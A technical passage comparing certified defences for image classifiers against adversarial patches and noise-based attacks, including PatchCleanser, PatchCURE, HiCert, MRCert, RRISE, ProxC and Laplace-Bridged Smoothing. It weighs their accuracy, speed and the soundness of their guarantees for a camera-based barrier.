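Another way to limit the patch's influence is to show an ordinary network one small piece of the image at a time and take a majority vote. Smoothed ViT, for example, can keep a vertical strip 19 pixels wide and blank out the rest. If a strip starts at each of the 224 columns, wrapping around at the edge, a 32-pixel patch touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips. A lead of more than 100 votes certifies the label. Unlike randomized smoothing, the method does no sampling, so the certificate has no chance of error.

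The original version, De-randomized Smoothing, made a ResNet more than 200 times slower. Later versions use vision transformers, which can skip the blank parts of the image, but Xiang and colleagues report that they still need more than ten times the computation of an undefended transformer. Each vote also uses less than a tenth of the image, which limits accuracy.

### Double masking

PatchCleanser, published in 2022, hides a small part of the image and runs the network on the rest. It works with any classifier and lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by only about one percentage point.

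The masks have to be large and numerous enough that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. Along one side of a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch can start at 193 positions. A 64-pixel mask completely hides the patch at 33 of those positions, so six masks are enough for one direction and 36 for both. Nine 96-pixel masks are enough for both directions, but each hides 18% of the image instead of 8%.

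To label an image, the program works as follows:

1. Classify one copy of the image for each mask. If all the copies have the same label, return it.
2. Otherwise, take each copy whose label differs from the majority and add every other mask to it in turn. If the label stays the same every time, return that label.
3. If no copy passes this test, return the majority label.

Suppose someone puts a sticker on a car to make a classifier label it "bus". The mask hides the sticker in one of the 36 copies, which gets the label "car", while the other 35 get "bus". The "car" copy no longer contains the sticker, so it keeps its label when a second mask hides another part of the image, and the program returns "car". If the sticker fools only one copy, the majority label is "car". The "bus" copy fails the test in step 2, because one of the added masks hides the sticker and the label changes to "car".

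An image is certified if its clean version keeps the correct label under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. The method then works against every possible patch. Some mask M always hides the patch, and any masked copy that includes M is identical to the clean image under the same masks. The copy with M alone therefore has the correct label and would pass step 2. A copy with a wrong label always fails step 2, because adding M restores the correct label.

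With 36 masks, certifying an image takes 666 passes, one for each of the 36 single-mask copies and 630 double-mask copies. According to *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), PatchCleanser takes 38 to 40 hours to certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or almost 3 seconds per image. Labelling an image without certifying it usually takes far fewer passes, because the program can stop after step 1 if all the copies agree.

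### Repeating only part of the network

PatchCURE, which Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, combines small receptive fields with double masking. It splits a network after layer k. The early layers have small receptive fields and run once per image. PatchCURE then applies double masking to their features instead of the pixels, so only the later layers run repeatedly. These layers can combine information from the whole image, which recovers some of the accuracy lost by using small receptive fields.

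The main tests use ViT-B, a vision transformer with 12 attention layers. It divides the image into a 14 by 14 grid of 16-pixel squares, and each layer normally exchanges information among all of them. In the early layers, PatchCURE limits this exchange to squares within the same region, which can be a strip 32 pixels wide, a strip 16 pixels wide or a 32-pixel square. A patch can then corrupt only the regions it touches, and the masks hide whole regions.

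If k = 12, all the attention layers run once and the program repeats only a small final classifier for each mask. If k = 0, the whole network runs for every mask, as in PatchCleanser. The table gives results for ImageNet with one 32-pixel square patch anywhere in the image. Xiang and colleagues measured the speeds on an RTX A4000, a workstation graphics card. For ECViT and ViP, they took the accuracies from the original papers and timed their own versions of the code.

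| Defence | Regions | Layers run once (k) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ViT-B) | | | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCURE | 32-pixel strips | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| | 16-pixel strips | 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| | squares | 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| | 32-pixel strips | 11 | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 |
| | 32-pixel strips | 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
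| | 32-pixel strips | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| | 32-pixel strips | 3 | 82.1% | 47.8% | 23.9 |
| | 16-pixel strips | 0 | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| | squares | 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchCleanser, fast setting | | | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, accurate setting | | | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchGuard | | | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| ECViT (crop voting) | | | 78.6% | 41.7% | 2.25 |
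| ViP (crop voting), accurate setting | | | 75.8% | 40.4% | 0.8 |
| Smoothed ViT (crop voting), accurate setting | | | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| Smoothed ViT (crop voting), fast setting | | | 67.3% | 33.0% | 20.5 |
| De-randomized Smoothing (crop voting) | | | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |

PatchCURE with 32-pixel strips and k = 12 is almost as fast as the undefended network, and it is faster and more accurate, by both measures, than every crop-voting method except ECViT, whose clean accuracy is 0.3 points higher. With k = 11, PatchCURE outperforms ECViT too. An operator therefore has little reason to choose crop voting for this task. ViP's accurate setting takes 224 times as much arithmetic as one pass of ViT-B.

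Much of the improvement over PatchGuard comes from applying double masking to the features. Xiang and colleagues did this using a BagNet with 17-pixel receptive fields and achieved 44.1% certified accuracy, compared with PatchGuard's 26.0%, although newer training methods may account for part of the gain. Replacing BagNet with a transformer mainly improved clean accuracy.

A larger network that runs once can be about as fast and accurate as a smaller one that repeats some layers. ViT-L, which has 24 attention layers, reached 80.3% clean and 47.7% certified accuracy when each layer ran once on 32-pixel strips. It processed 58.0 images a second, about the same as ViT-B with k = 9, which was slightly less accurate. But ViT-L needed 1,203 megabytes of memory, compared with 516 for ViT-B.

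### Choosing a model for 30 images a second

On the same graphics card, PatchCleanser and PatchCURE with k = 3 are too slow for a camera that delivers 30 images a second. Of the models in the table that are fast enough, the one with 32-pixel strips and k = 6 has the highest clean accuracy (81.8%) and certified accuracy (47.5%).

The single-pass version with 16-pixel strips is 5.5 points less accurate than the k = 6 version on clean images, but its certified accuracy is only 0.4 points lower, a difference that could be chance. It runs at 182 images a second and takes about a quarter of the arithmetic. The k = 6 version is the better choice for an operator who expects few attacks and whose card has nothing else to do. The single-pass version is better if energy is scarce or the card has to serve several cameras.

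The speed of 34.4 images a second is an average over clean images, and an attacker can lower it by making the masked copies disagree. A 32-pixel patch touches at most two of the seven strips, so six masks are enough, one for each neighbouring pair of strips. With k = 6, the second half of the network runs six times if all the copies agree. If they disagree, the program may also have to try all 15 pairs of masks, which brings the total to 21 runs. This is equivalent to 11 full passes, compared with an average of 4.3 in the published measurements. If running time is proportional to the number of arithmetic operations, speed could fall to about 14 images a second. The single-pass version barely slows down, because it repeats only the small final classifier. These are throughput figures, so a system with a deadline for each image also needs a latency test.

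A version with 16-pixel strips and k = 9 may be better than any in the table. Zhou and colleagues tested 16-pixel strips with k = 6 and measured 81.4% clean and 53.4% certified accuracy, the latter six points higher than with 32-pixel strips. The k = 6 version needs about twice as many masks, so it would probably process only about 20 images a second on the A4000. With k = 9, the same strips should allow roughly 40 images a second, and certified accuracy should fall between the 47.1% measured at k = 12 and the 53.4% at k = 6. The operator should test the k = 9 version before deciding.

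The bus barrier needs a certificate for each live image labelled "bus", so its program has to run every pair of masks. With 32-pixel strips and k = 6, that again takes the equivalent of 11 passes, just within the barrier's limit of 12. At the barrier's 5 to 7 milliseconds per pass, certifying an image, including cropping and resizing, uses about 0.8 joules and takes at most 87 milliseconds. This version exceeded the barrier's accuracy targets on CIFAR-10.

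High clean accuracy doesn't guarantee high certified accuracy. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the same version reached 95.7% clean accuracy but only 33.8% certified accuracy. Two masks can probably hide enough of a digit to make it look like another one, whereas a bus that fills the frame is likely to remain recognisable.

### Trying to recover the label with one round of masks

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid the second round of masking. Its masks overlap so that at least k of them hide the patch, wherever it is (this k is unrelated to PatchCURE's layers). If all the masked copies of the image get the same label, the program returns it. If they disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the program returns that label, assuming those copies are the ones where the patch is hidden. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

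With k = 6 and a patch covering 2% of the image, the reported accuracy on ImageNet is 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy in the same comparison is 62.1%.

The proofs in the paper show that enough masks hide the patch, but not that the vote then returns the correct label. Suppose six masked copies of an image of a car hide the patch and get the label "car". An attacker could design the patch so that one of the remaining copies also gets "car" and all the others get "bus". "Car" then appears seven times, no label appears exactly six times, and the program returns the majority label, "bus". This can happen even if every masked copy of the clean image gets the correct label. Until someone proves that the voting rule is safe, an operator shouldn't treat the 75.5% as certified accuracy.

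CertMask is also unlikely to be faster than PatchCleanser, because it needs many more masks. Its number of passes grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's can grow with the square, as Lyu and colleagues point out. But for 48-pixel masks and a 32-pixel patch, their formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks per image, with one pass each. At the A4000's speed for ViT-B, that would take about 6 seconds, compared with about half a second for PatchCleanser. Lyu and colleagues report no running times.

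### Detecting an attack

One round of masks is enough to detect an attack. The program raises an alarm if the network gives any masked copy a different label from the full image. Suppose the network labels every masked copy of the clean image correctly. If a patch then makes it mislabel the full image, the copy that hides the patch still gets the correct label, and the disagreement triggers the alarm. The alarm does not show which label is correct.

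This weaker guarantee covers more images. When Xiang and colleagues used the single-pass PatchCURE with 32-pixel strips for detection, certified accuracy rose from 44.2% to 64.7%, at about the same speed. Clean accuracy fell from 78.3% to 64.7%, because the system returns a prediction only when all the copies agree. Masking the pixels and running the full network for each mask raised both accuracies to 74.3% but reduced the speed to 2.5 images a second.

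Before MRCert, Zhou, Wei and colleagues developed a detection method called HiCert. HiCert, presented in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), extends certificates to images for which the network mislabels some masked copies, provided it has low confidence in those labels. HiCert also raises an alarm whenever the network's confidence in its label for any masked copy falls below a threshold.

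The proof again depends on the copy that hides the patch, because the attacker cannot change that copy. If the classifier labels it correctly, the label differs from the wrong label on the full image, which triggers the alarm. If the classifier labels it incorrectly, its confidence is below the threshold, which also triggers the alarm.

The table shows results for 32-pixel patches on ImageNet, where the network's clean accuracy is 82.5%. At a threshold of 0, only disagreement triggers the alarm.

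| Confidence threshold | Certified accuracy | False alarms on correctly labelled clean images | Images correct, certified and without a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| 0.7 | 81.2% | 37.6% | 51.5% |
| 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

Certified accuracy is misleading here because it includes images that trigger an alarm even without an attack. With a threshold of 1, every image would trigger the alarm and be certified. When the threshold rises from 0 to 0.8, certified accuracy increases by almost 13 points, but the share of images the system can use with a guarantee falls from 69.3% to 42.4%.

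A high threshold can still make sense when missing an attack is much worse than a false alarm. In a test with real attacks on ImageNet, HiCert with a threshold of 0.8 caught every successful attack on 94% of images, compared with 67.2% when only disagreement triggered the alarm. The high threshold also filters out ordinary mistakes, and 97.5% of the clean images that triggered no alarm had the correct label, up from 91.3%.

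HiCert takes 0.16 seconds per image with 36 masks. Zhou and colleagues report that fewer, larger masks can reduce this to 0.02 seconds without much loss of performance, which would be fast enough for 30 images a second.

The detection guarantee applies to a live image only if the clean version of that image met the condition. The system can't check this because the image it receives may already have been attacked, so the absence of an alarm doesn't certify the image. Detection therefore doesn't meet the bus barrier's requirement for a pointwise guarantee, but running every pair of masks does.

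### Certifying an image that already has a patch on it

The usual live check with double masking certifies a label only if every masked copy gets the same label as the full image. If a patch has changed the label of an image that would otherwise qualify, the copy that hides the patch gets a different label and the check fails. PatchCURE may still return the correct label, but it cannot certify it.

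The barrier can stay closed when this happens. A car that reads traffic signs has a harder problem, because a sticker on a sign appears in every image of it, so waiting for the next image doesn't help.

MRCert can certify some of these images. A certificate for a received image has to cover every image that differs from it by one patch. If the received image already contains a patch, some of those images contain two, so the program needs more masks:

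1. If every pair of masks leaves the label unchanged, return the label of the full image. Certify it if every set of three masks also leaves it unchanged.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask whose copy keeps its label when any two further masks are added. Return that label, and certify it if the label also survives any three further masks.
3. Otherwise, look for two masks whose copy keeps its label when any two further masks are added. Return that label without a certificate.
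4. If this also fails, return the label of the full image without a certificate.

If a clean image keeps the correct label under every set of four masks, MRCert guarantees both the correct label and a certificate after any single-patch attack on it. The last column of the table shows the share of ImageNet images that meet this condition. All three methods use vision transformers, and PatchCURE and MRCert use the same one, with 16-pixel strips and k = 6.

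| Patch width | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certificate also survives an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| | Crop voting | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |
| | Crop voting | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet images with 32-pixel patches, and the undefended network mislabelled all of them. MRCert labelled 49.0% correctly and certified 24.8%. PatchCURE labelled 62.2% correctly but certified none. MRCert does better with fewer classes to confuse. On the ten classes of Imagenette, it certifies 66.7% of clean images against any attack with a 32-pixel patch.

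Certifying the ImageNet validation set with MRCert took 34 hours on one RTX 3090 graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. With 16-pixel strips, 12 masks are enough for a 32-pixel patch, but there are 793 possible combinations of one to four masks. At this speed, MRCert can't certify every frame of a video, but a system could run it on a few important images.

### Patch size, shape and number

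If a patch is larger than the designer planned for, the guarantee no longer holds. Masks that are 64 pixels wide and start 33 pixels apart hide any 32-pixel patch. A 40-pixel patch fits inside a mask at only 25 of every 33 positions, so an attacker can place it where no mask hides all of it.

In tests by Lyu and colleagues, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 66.4% when it was set up for patches covering 1% of the image to 62.1% for 2% and 59.0% for 3%.

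Xiang and colleagues found that as the patch grew, PatchCURE's single-pass version with 32-pixel strips lost certified accuracy fastest, the version with square regions held up better and PatchCleanser did best. A 64-pixel patch can touch three of the seven strips, or 43% of the image, but only 9 of the 49 squares, or 18%. If large stickers are a realistic threat, the squares may be worth their lower clean accuracy.

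The shape of the patch matters as well as its area. A sticker measuring 16 by 64 pixels has the same area as a 32-pixel square, but PatchCleanser's 64-pixel masks hide it completely at only a few positions. Vertical strips handle a tall, narrow sticker well, because a mask over two neighbouring strips hides a sticker up to 32 pixels wide and as tall as the image, but they don't offer this protection against a wide, flat sticker.

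A second sticker also invalidates a certificate for one patch. PatchCURE can recover the label despite two patches only if the label stays the same under every set of four masks. MRCert uses the same condition for certificates that survive an attack. The 15.6% in the table above is therefore also PatchCURE's certified accuracy on ImageNet against two 32-pixel patches, compared with 53.4% against one.

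The maximum patch size in pixels also depends on how close the patch can get to the camera. If a vehicle can stop at half the planned distance from the bus barrier's camera, a 43-centimetre sticker is 64 pixels wide instead of 32, and the designer has to choose masks for the 64-pixel width.

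## Learned and analytic shortcuts that replace sampling

Randomized smoothing certifies an image against ℓ2 perturbations by taking a vote over the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of it, which can take up to 100,000 passes. Three methods from 2026 are designed to reach similar accuracy with about one pass. RRISE trains a second network to predict the vote, ProxC replaces most of the voting with a quick test, and Laplace-Bridged Smoothing calculates the effect of the noise from a formula. RRISE and ProxC weaken smoothing's guarantee, and Laplace-Bridged Smoothing loses it altogether.

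### Pointwise and marginal guarantees

Smoothing gives a pointwise guarantee. For any image, however unusual, the chance that the sampled noise produces too large a certified radius is at most 0.1%.

A marginal guarantee limits only the average failure rate over many images. Suppose a check wrongly approves answers changed by an attacker on at most 5% of images. It might fail occasionally on every image, or it might fail every time on the same one image in twenty. If the bus barrier used a check that failed in the second way, an attacker whose car was among that 5% could open the barrier every day.

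The 5% is a share of all images, including those the check rejects. If the check approves 56% of images, up to 9% of the approved answers could be wrong because of an attack.

RRISE and ProxC both use conformal calibration to obtain marginal guarantees. This technique measures a program's errors on sample images and sets a safety margin that covers most of those errors. It assumes that new images come from the same source as the samples.

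### RRISE predicts the vote

RRISE, published in June, works in four steps:

1. Run 10,000 noisy copies of each training image through the original network and record each class's share of the vote.
2. Copy the network and retrain its last layer to predict these shares from the image without noise. The new network is called a surrogate.
3. On separate calibration images, sample the real votes and measure how far the surrogate overestimates the leading share. Choose an offset δ that covers the overestimate on most of these images.
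4. For a new image, run the surrogate once, subtract δ from the leading share and put the result into smoothing's radius formula.

On CIFAR-10, *RRISE* uses 1,000 calibration images and permits a failure rate of 25%. The offset is then the 752nd smallest of the 1,000 overestimates, about 0.02. If the surrogate predicts a share of 95%, the program subtracts the offset to get 93%, which gives a radius of 0.37 at σ = 0.25.

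On all four test sets, the reported accuracy of RRISE is within 0.84 percentage points of smoothing with 10,000 passes. On CIFAR-10, for example, RRISE reached 70.3% and smoothing 70.9%. But these figures are for a radius of 0, which counts every correct answer with any certificate, and both methods were allowed a 25% failure rate, while smoothing normally allows 0.1%.

A stricter failure rate requires a larger offset. Since no predicted share can exceed 100%, the offset limits the radius that RRISE can certify. The table gives the measured offsets and the resulting radius limits. The noise level was 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and 0.10 for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes).

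| Permitted failure rate | CIFAR-10: offset | Largest radius | CIFAR-100: offset | Largest radius | Tiny ImageNet: offset | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.57 | none | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.76 | none | 0.66 | none |

An offset above 0.5 rules out every certificate, so certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 should be zero at failure rates of 5% and 1%. But *RRISE* lists 33.9% at all four rates, and the figures for the other test sets don't change with the offset either. The listed accuracies therefore seem to leave out the offset. If so, the true loss is probably larger than 0.84 points.

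### What RRISE proves

RRISE's proof shows that, apart from the permitted failures, a positive radius means the surrogate and the smoothed classifier agree on the image, and the smoothed classifier keeps that label throughout the radius. But the live system runs the surrogate, which could still change its label within that radius.

An attack also undermines the calibration, because the proof assumes that each new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, and a deliberately altered image does not. The offset covers the surrogate's overestimates on ordinary images, but an attacker can look for a small change that makes the surrogate overestimate by much more.

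The radius is therefore meaningful only if the operator knows the image is unaltered and a smoothed classifier labels it, which usually takes about 100 passes.

This restriction makes the training compute hard to recover. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 10,000 noisy copies of each take 500 million passes, or about 14 hours at 0.1 milliseconds per pass. Each training image takes as many passes as one ordinary certificate, so RRISE saves compute overall only after it has certified about as many images as it trained on, which is 50,000 for CIFAR-10 and 100,000 for Tiny ImageNet.

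A camera that delivers 10 images a second reaches 100,000 in less than three hours, but the proof doesn't cover live images that an attacker may have altered. Measuring certified accuracy before deployment is a legitimate use, but it takes only about a thousand images. RRISE is most useful for a large archive of trusted images, where it could find the images on which the smoothed classifier is least robust.

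Break-even comes later if the alternative is smoothing that stops sampling early. *RRISE* reports breaking even with two such methods after 181,000 to 211,000 images on CIFAR-10. The paper says these methods average 7,281 and 5,883 passes per image, but its break-even figures match looser settings that average 2,758 and 2,373. At the stated averages, RRISE would break even after about 69,000 and 85,000 images, respectively.

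Training can also take less computation. Using 500 noisy copies per training image instead of 10,000 cut the number of passes to a twentieth, and the reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, to 70.4%. Retraining every layer instead of only the last reduced the offset on CIFAR-100 from 0.16 to almost zero, again at a failure rate of 25%.

### An earlier surrogate

In 2024, Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta proposed a similar surrogate called Accelerated Smoothing. It learns from the same kind of vote counts but has no calibration step, so nothing limits how far its predictions can exceed the true vote. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, generating the training data for Accelerated Smoothing took 180 to 190 hours.

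For a fair comparison, *RRISE* adds its own calibration to the older surrogate and reports that RRISE's certified accuracy is 1.9 times the older surrogate's on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 times on Tiny ImageNet. However, RRISE started from the trained original network, while the older surrogate started from random weights. When both started from the trained network, the older surrogate did better, with 40.0% against 33.9% on CIFAR-100 and 29.1% against 27.4% on Tiny ImageNet. But it needed larger offsets (0.42 against 0.16 on CIFAR-100), so it could certify only smaller radii.

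### ProxC tunes a quick test in advance

ProxC, the live check that Zargarbashi and colleagues published in November, limits the average rate of wrong approvals. Unlike RRISE, it still covers images that an attacker has altered.

The system first labels the image by a vote over 50 noisy copies. It then runs the network on one more noisy copy and certifies the label if the network's confidence in it exceeds a threshold. Certification takes one pass, which brings the total to 51.

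The operator sets the threshold beforehand using a few hundred unlabelled images, after computing an ordinary smoothing certificate for each. No attack within the radius can change a certified label, so only images without a certificate can lead to wrong approvals.

Suppose the operator accepts wrong approvals on 5% of images, at a radius of 0.14 and σ = 0.5. An attacker can make the network more confident, so the limit on unaltered images has to be lower than 5%. The formula that limits how far an attacker can shift a smoothed vote also applies here:

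Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5) = 2.7%.

If the test approves uncertified images at an average rate of 2.7% before an attack, no attack within the radius can raise that average above 5%.

With 500 calibration images, the threshold has to satisfy (k + 1)/501 ≤ 2.7%, where k is the number of uncertified images that pass the test, so k can be at most 12. The extra 1 accounts for the new image. Smoothing certifies about 70% of ImageNet images at this radius, so about 150 of the 500 are uncertified. The operator picks the lowest threshold that no more than 12 of those 150 exceed.

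The table shows results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet at σ = 0.5. For ProxC, certified accuracy is the share of images with a correct and approved label.

| Radius | Smoothing, 2,000 passes: certified accuracy | ProxC, 51 passes: certified accuracy | Images ProxC approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% | 56.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| 0.50 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 29.0% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | none | none |

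ProxC loses accuracy quickly as the radius grows because the limit on unaltered images shrinks. At a radius of 0.5, the limit is 0.41%, and the operator needs at least 244 calibration images before the test can approve anything. At a radius of 1.0, the limit is 0.013%, which would require about 7,500 calibration images.

At radius 0.14, ProxC's 48.5% is higher than the 41.2% of the largest LipNeXt, the best single-pass model, but LipNeXt's certificate holds for every certified image. By the earlier rough estimate for ResNet-50, ordinary smoothing with only 80 passes would certify about 45% of images at this radius, also with a pointwise guarantee. An operator who can run 51 passes may find the stronger guarantee worth another 29.

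### Variants of ProxC

A variant called ProxC-A uses the same noisy copy for the label and the test, so it needs only one pass, and its calibration needs no smoothing certificates. The label depends on a single draw of noise, so running the same image again may give a different label. The guarantee limits how often the system approves a label that differs from the network's label for the unaltered image. On attacked CIFAR-10 images, ProxC-A's certified accuracy was 34.3% at a radius of 0.12, compared with 38.5% for ProxC. At 0.25, the two were about equal.

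Another variant, ProxC-H, uses more computation during calibration. It runs 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image to estimate how often the test would accept that image, which allows a less conservative threshold. Zargarbashi and colleagues tried it on ImageNet with a vision transformer and a diffusion model that removes the noise first. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 34.0% to 42.1%, compared with 51.6% for full smoothing. At 0.75, where plain ProxC accepts no images, ProxC-H reached 35.1%. Calibrating on 400 images takes about 8 million extra passes, but the operator does this only once.

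### Where ProxC's errors fall

On CIFAR-10 images altered by an attack designed for smoothed classifiers, ProxC's rate of wrong approvals averaged less than 1% at every radius above 0, well under the permitted 5%.

However, the errors were unevenly spread across classes. At a radius of 0.12 on CIFAR-10, about 6% of the unaltered images that ProxC approved had no smoothing certificate, with rates of 12% for cats and deer and 4% for ships. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the attacker has no control over which kinds of images arrive, but an attacker who can choose what to photograph will choose the weakest class. An operator could set a separate threshold for each class, but would need more calibration images.

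The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so the approval rate for uncertified images also depends on which set is used. With 500 images at a radius of 0.12, this rate averaged 2.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between sets. With 5,000 images, the standard deviation fell to 0.3 points.

Repeated attempts are a further problem for a camera. Suppose an attacked image fools the 50-copy vote and has a 10% chance of passing ProxC's test. If the barrier tries 10 images a second for 3 seconds, with fresh noise and the same chance each time, the car gets through 96% of the time. At ordinary smoothing's error limit of 0.1%, 30 attempts succeed at most 3% of the time. Counting all images of one vehicle as a single attempt could lower ProxC's risk.

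### ProxC's fallback mode

ProxC can also be used to select which images need full smoothing. In this fallback mode, the system accepts the label if it satisfies the quick test and otherwise computes the ordinary certificate with 1,950 more passes.

On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the test rejected 39.9% of images, so the average was 829 passes per image instead of 2,000. The test rejects more images at larger radii, which raised the average to 1,042 passes at 0.25 and 1,512 at 0.5.

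The fallback mode approved 72.4% of images at 0.14, compared with 70.1% for smoothing alone. This is not an improvement, because some of the images that only the quick test approves lack a valid certificate. The guarantee is still marginal, even though many of the images went through full smoothing. The slowest images take 2,001 passes, slightly more than without the quick test, and an attacker can slow down an image by making the test reject it.

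Stopping the sampling early may save as much without weakening the guarantee. With staged sampling at a radius of 0.14 and σ = 0.5, about 79 matching votes out of the first 100 are enough for a certificate. More than half of the ImageNet images have a true vote share of at least 84%, so most of those would finish after about 150 passes, including the 50 used to choose the label. Zargarbashi and colleagues leave combining ProxC with early stopping to future work.

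### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, published in April, needs no second network and no calibration images. It tries to calculate the result of the vote from the network's behaviour at the image itself:

1. Run the network once on the image, and calculate how each of its final features would respond to a small change in each pixel.
2. Treat the network as linear around the image. Random noise in the pixels then produces normally distributed class scores, whose spread follows from a formula. The formula also adds some uncertainty about the weights of the last layer.
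3. Replace this distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of class probabilities. The conversion formula is called the Laplace bridge.
4. Draw 100,000 lists, count how often the leading class has the highest probability, and put that share into smoothing's formulas as if it were a count of votes.

Drawing a list takes far less time than running the network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that, on an A100, its method takes 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet, compared with 9.8 and 123.5 seconds for standard smoothing. The paper also claims that the method "preserves formal robustness guarantees" and works on networks trained without noise.

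The paper's own results contradict the first claim. The table gives certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 for networks trained without noise.

| Test set | Radius | Direct sampling | Laplace-Bridged Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 8.4% | 85.4% |
| | 0.5 | 0.8% | 81.1% |
| | 1.0 | 0.0% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet | 0 | 0.4% | 67.0% |
| | 0.5 | 0.2% | 58.2% |
| | 1.0 | 0.0% | 46.5% |

At radius 0, a certificate only requires the label to win more than half the votes. Direct sampling with 100,000 copies measures each vote share to within about half a percentage point, so it misses only majorities very close to 50%. It found a correct majority for 8.4% of the CIFAR-10 images, while the approximation reported one for 85.4%. The approximation therefore certified at least 77% of the images without a majority in the sampled votes to support it.

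### Which classifier does the bound describe?

The radius formula applies to the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over noisy images. The table shows that the calculated vote share is not a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's actual vote share, so the certificate does not hold for that classifier.

The formula doesn't apply to the original network either, because smoothing doesn't certify a network's answer on a single image without noise. A change of about 0.07 fooled the ordinary network in Brau and colleagues' example, yet Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reports certificates at a radius of 1.0 for three quarters of CIFAR-10 images.

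The smoothing proof requires one fixed function, averaged over the noise around each image. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing constructs a new linear approximation for every image, so the shares it calculates for each label are not averages of a single function. The proof therefore would not cover a new classifier that returned the label with the largest share.

The linear approximation is probably the main source of error. Its derivation assumes small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical ℓ2 size of 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28. A network's response to tiny changes is a poor guide to its behavior that far from the original image.

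The paper proves a bound on one error, the difference between the distribution of scores in step 2 and the Dirichlet distribution in step 3. The proof assumes that the scores vary little under noise, and it includes a constant whose value the paper doesn't calculate. The paper proves no bound on the error from treating the network as linear. The final calculation subtracts neither error from the vote share, so the stated 99.9% confidence covers only the random drawing of lists in step 4, and drawing more lists doesn't reduce either error.

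Training the network with noise raised the accuracy of direct sampling on CIFAR-10 from 8.4% to 63.4%, because the network's predictions became much steadier under noise. A good approximation should improve too, but Laplace-Bridged Smoothing did slightly worse on a network trained with noise. According to the paper, such training spreads out the scores, which makes the approximation less accurate.

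Even the time saving is smaller than the paper's runtime analysis suggests, because the analysis includes the conversion and the drawing of lists but omits the forward pass and the derivatives in step 1. At the measured speeds, direct sampling could run about 7,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image in 0.7 seconds, or almost 9,000 copies of an ImageNet image in 10.8 seconds. At σ = 0.5, 7,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of 1.5 with smoothing's full guarantee, if the network was trained with noise.

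An operator shouldn't treat the accuracies reported for Laplace-Bridged Smoothing as certified accuracy. The method might still help rank images by stability, but someone would first have to show that its ranking agrees with the one from direct sampling.

### Checking a fast certificate

An operator can check any method that claims smoothing's guarantee without smoothing's cost:

1. **Identify the classifier that the proof covers.** Write down which program returns the label in the live system and which one the theorem is about. If they differ, as with RRISE, ask what happens when an attacker alters the image and the live program labels the altered version.

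2. **Follow every approximation to the final bound.** Each one needs a proven limit on its error, as a number, and the program has to subtract that number before it calculates the radius, as Ugare and colleagues do for compressed networks. A proof that the error shrinks under ideal conditions is not enough.

3. **Compare with heavy sampling.** Take 300 images from the intended camera and run 100,000 noisy copies of each. At the A100 speeds above, this takes about 50 minutes for CIFAR-10 images and 10 hours for ImageNet images. From the votes for the label that the fast method returned, calculate an upper bound on the true share and the radius that this share would allow. Count the images on which the fast method claims more. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of error, three or more such images would be very unlikely. If the method permits an average failure rate of 5%, about 15 would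 be normal. Finding none suggests a failure rate below about 1% on this kind of image, but it doesn't prove that any particular certificate is valid.

4. **Repeat the comparison on attacked images.** The attack should try to raise the fast method's confidence as well as change the label, because a method calibrated on ordinary images may fail only on altered ones.

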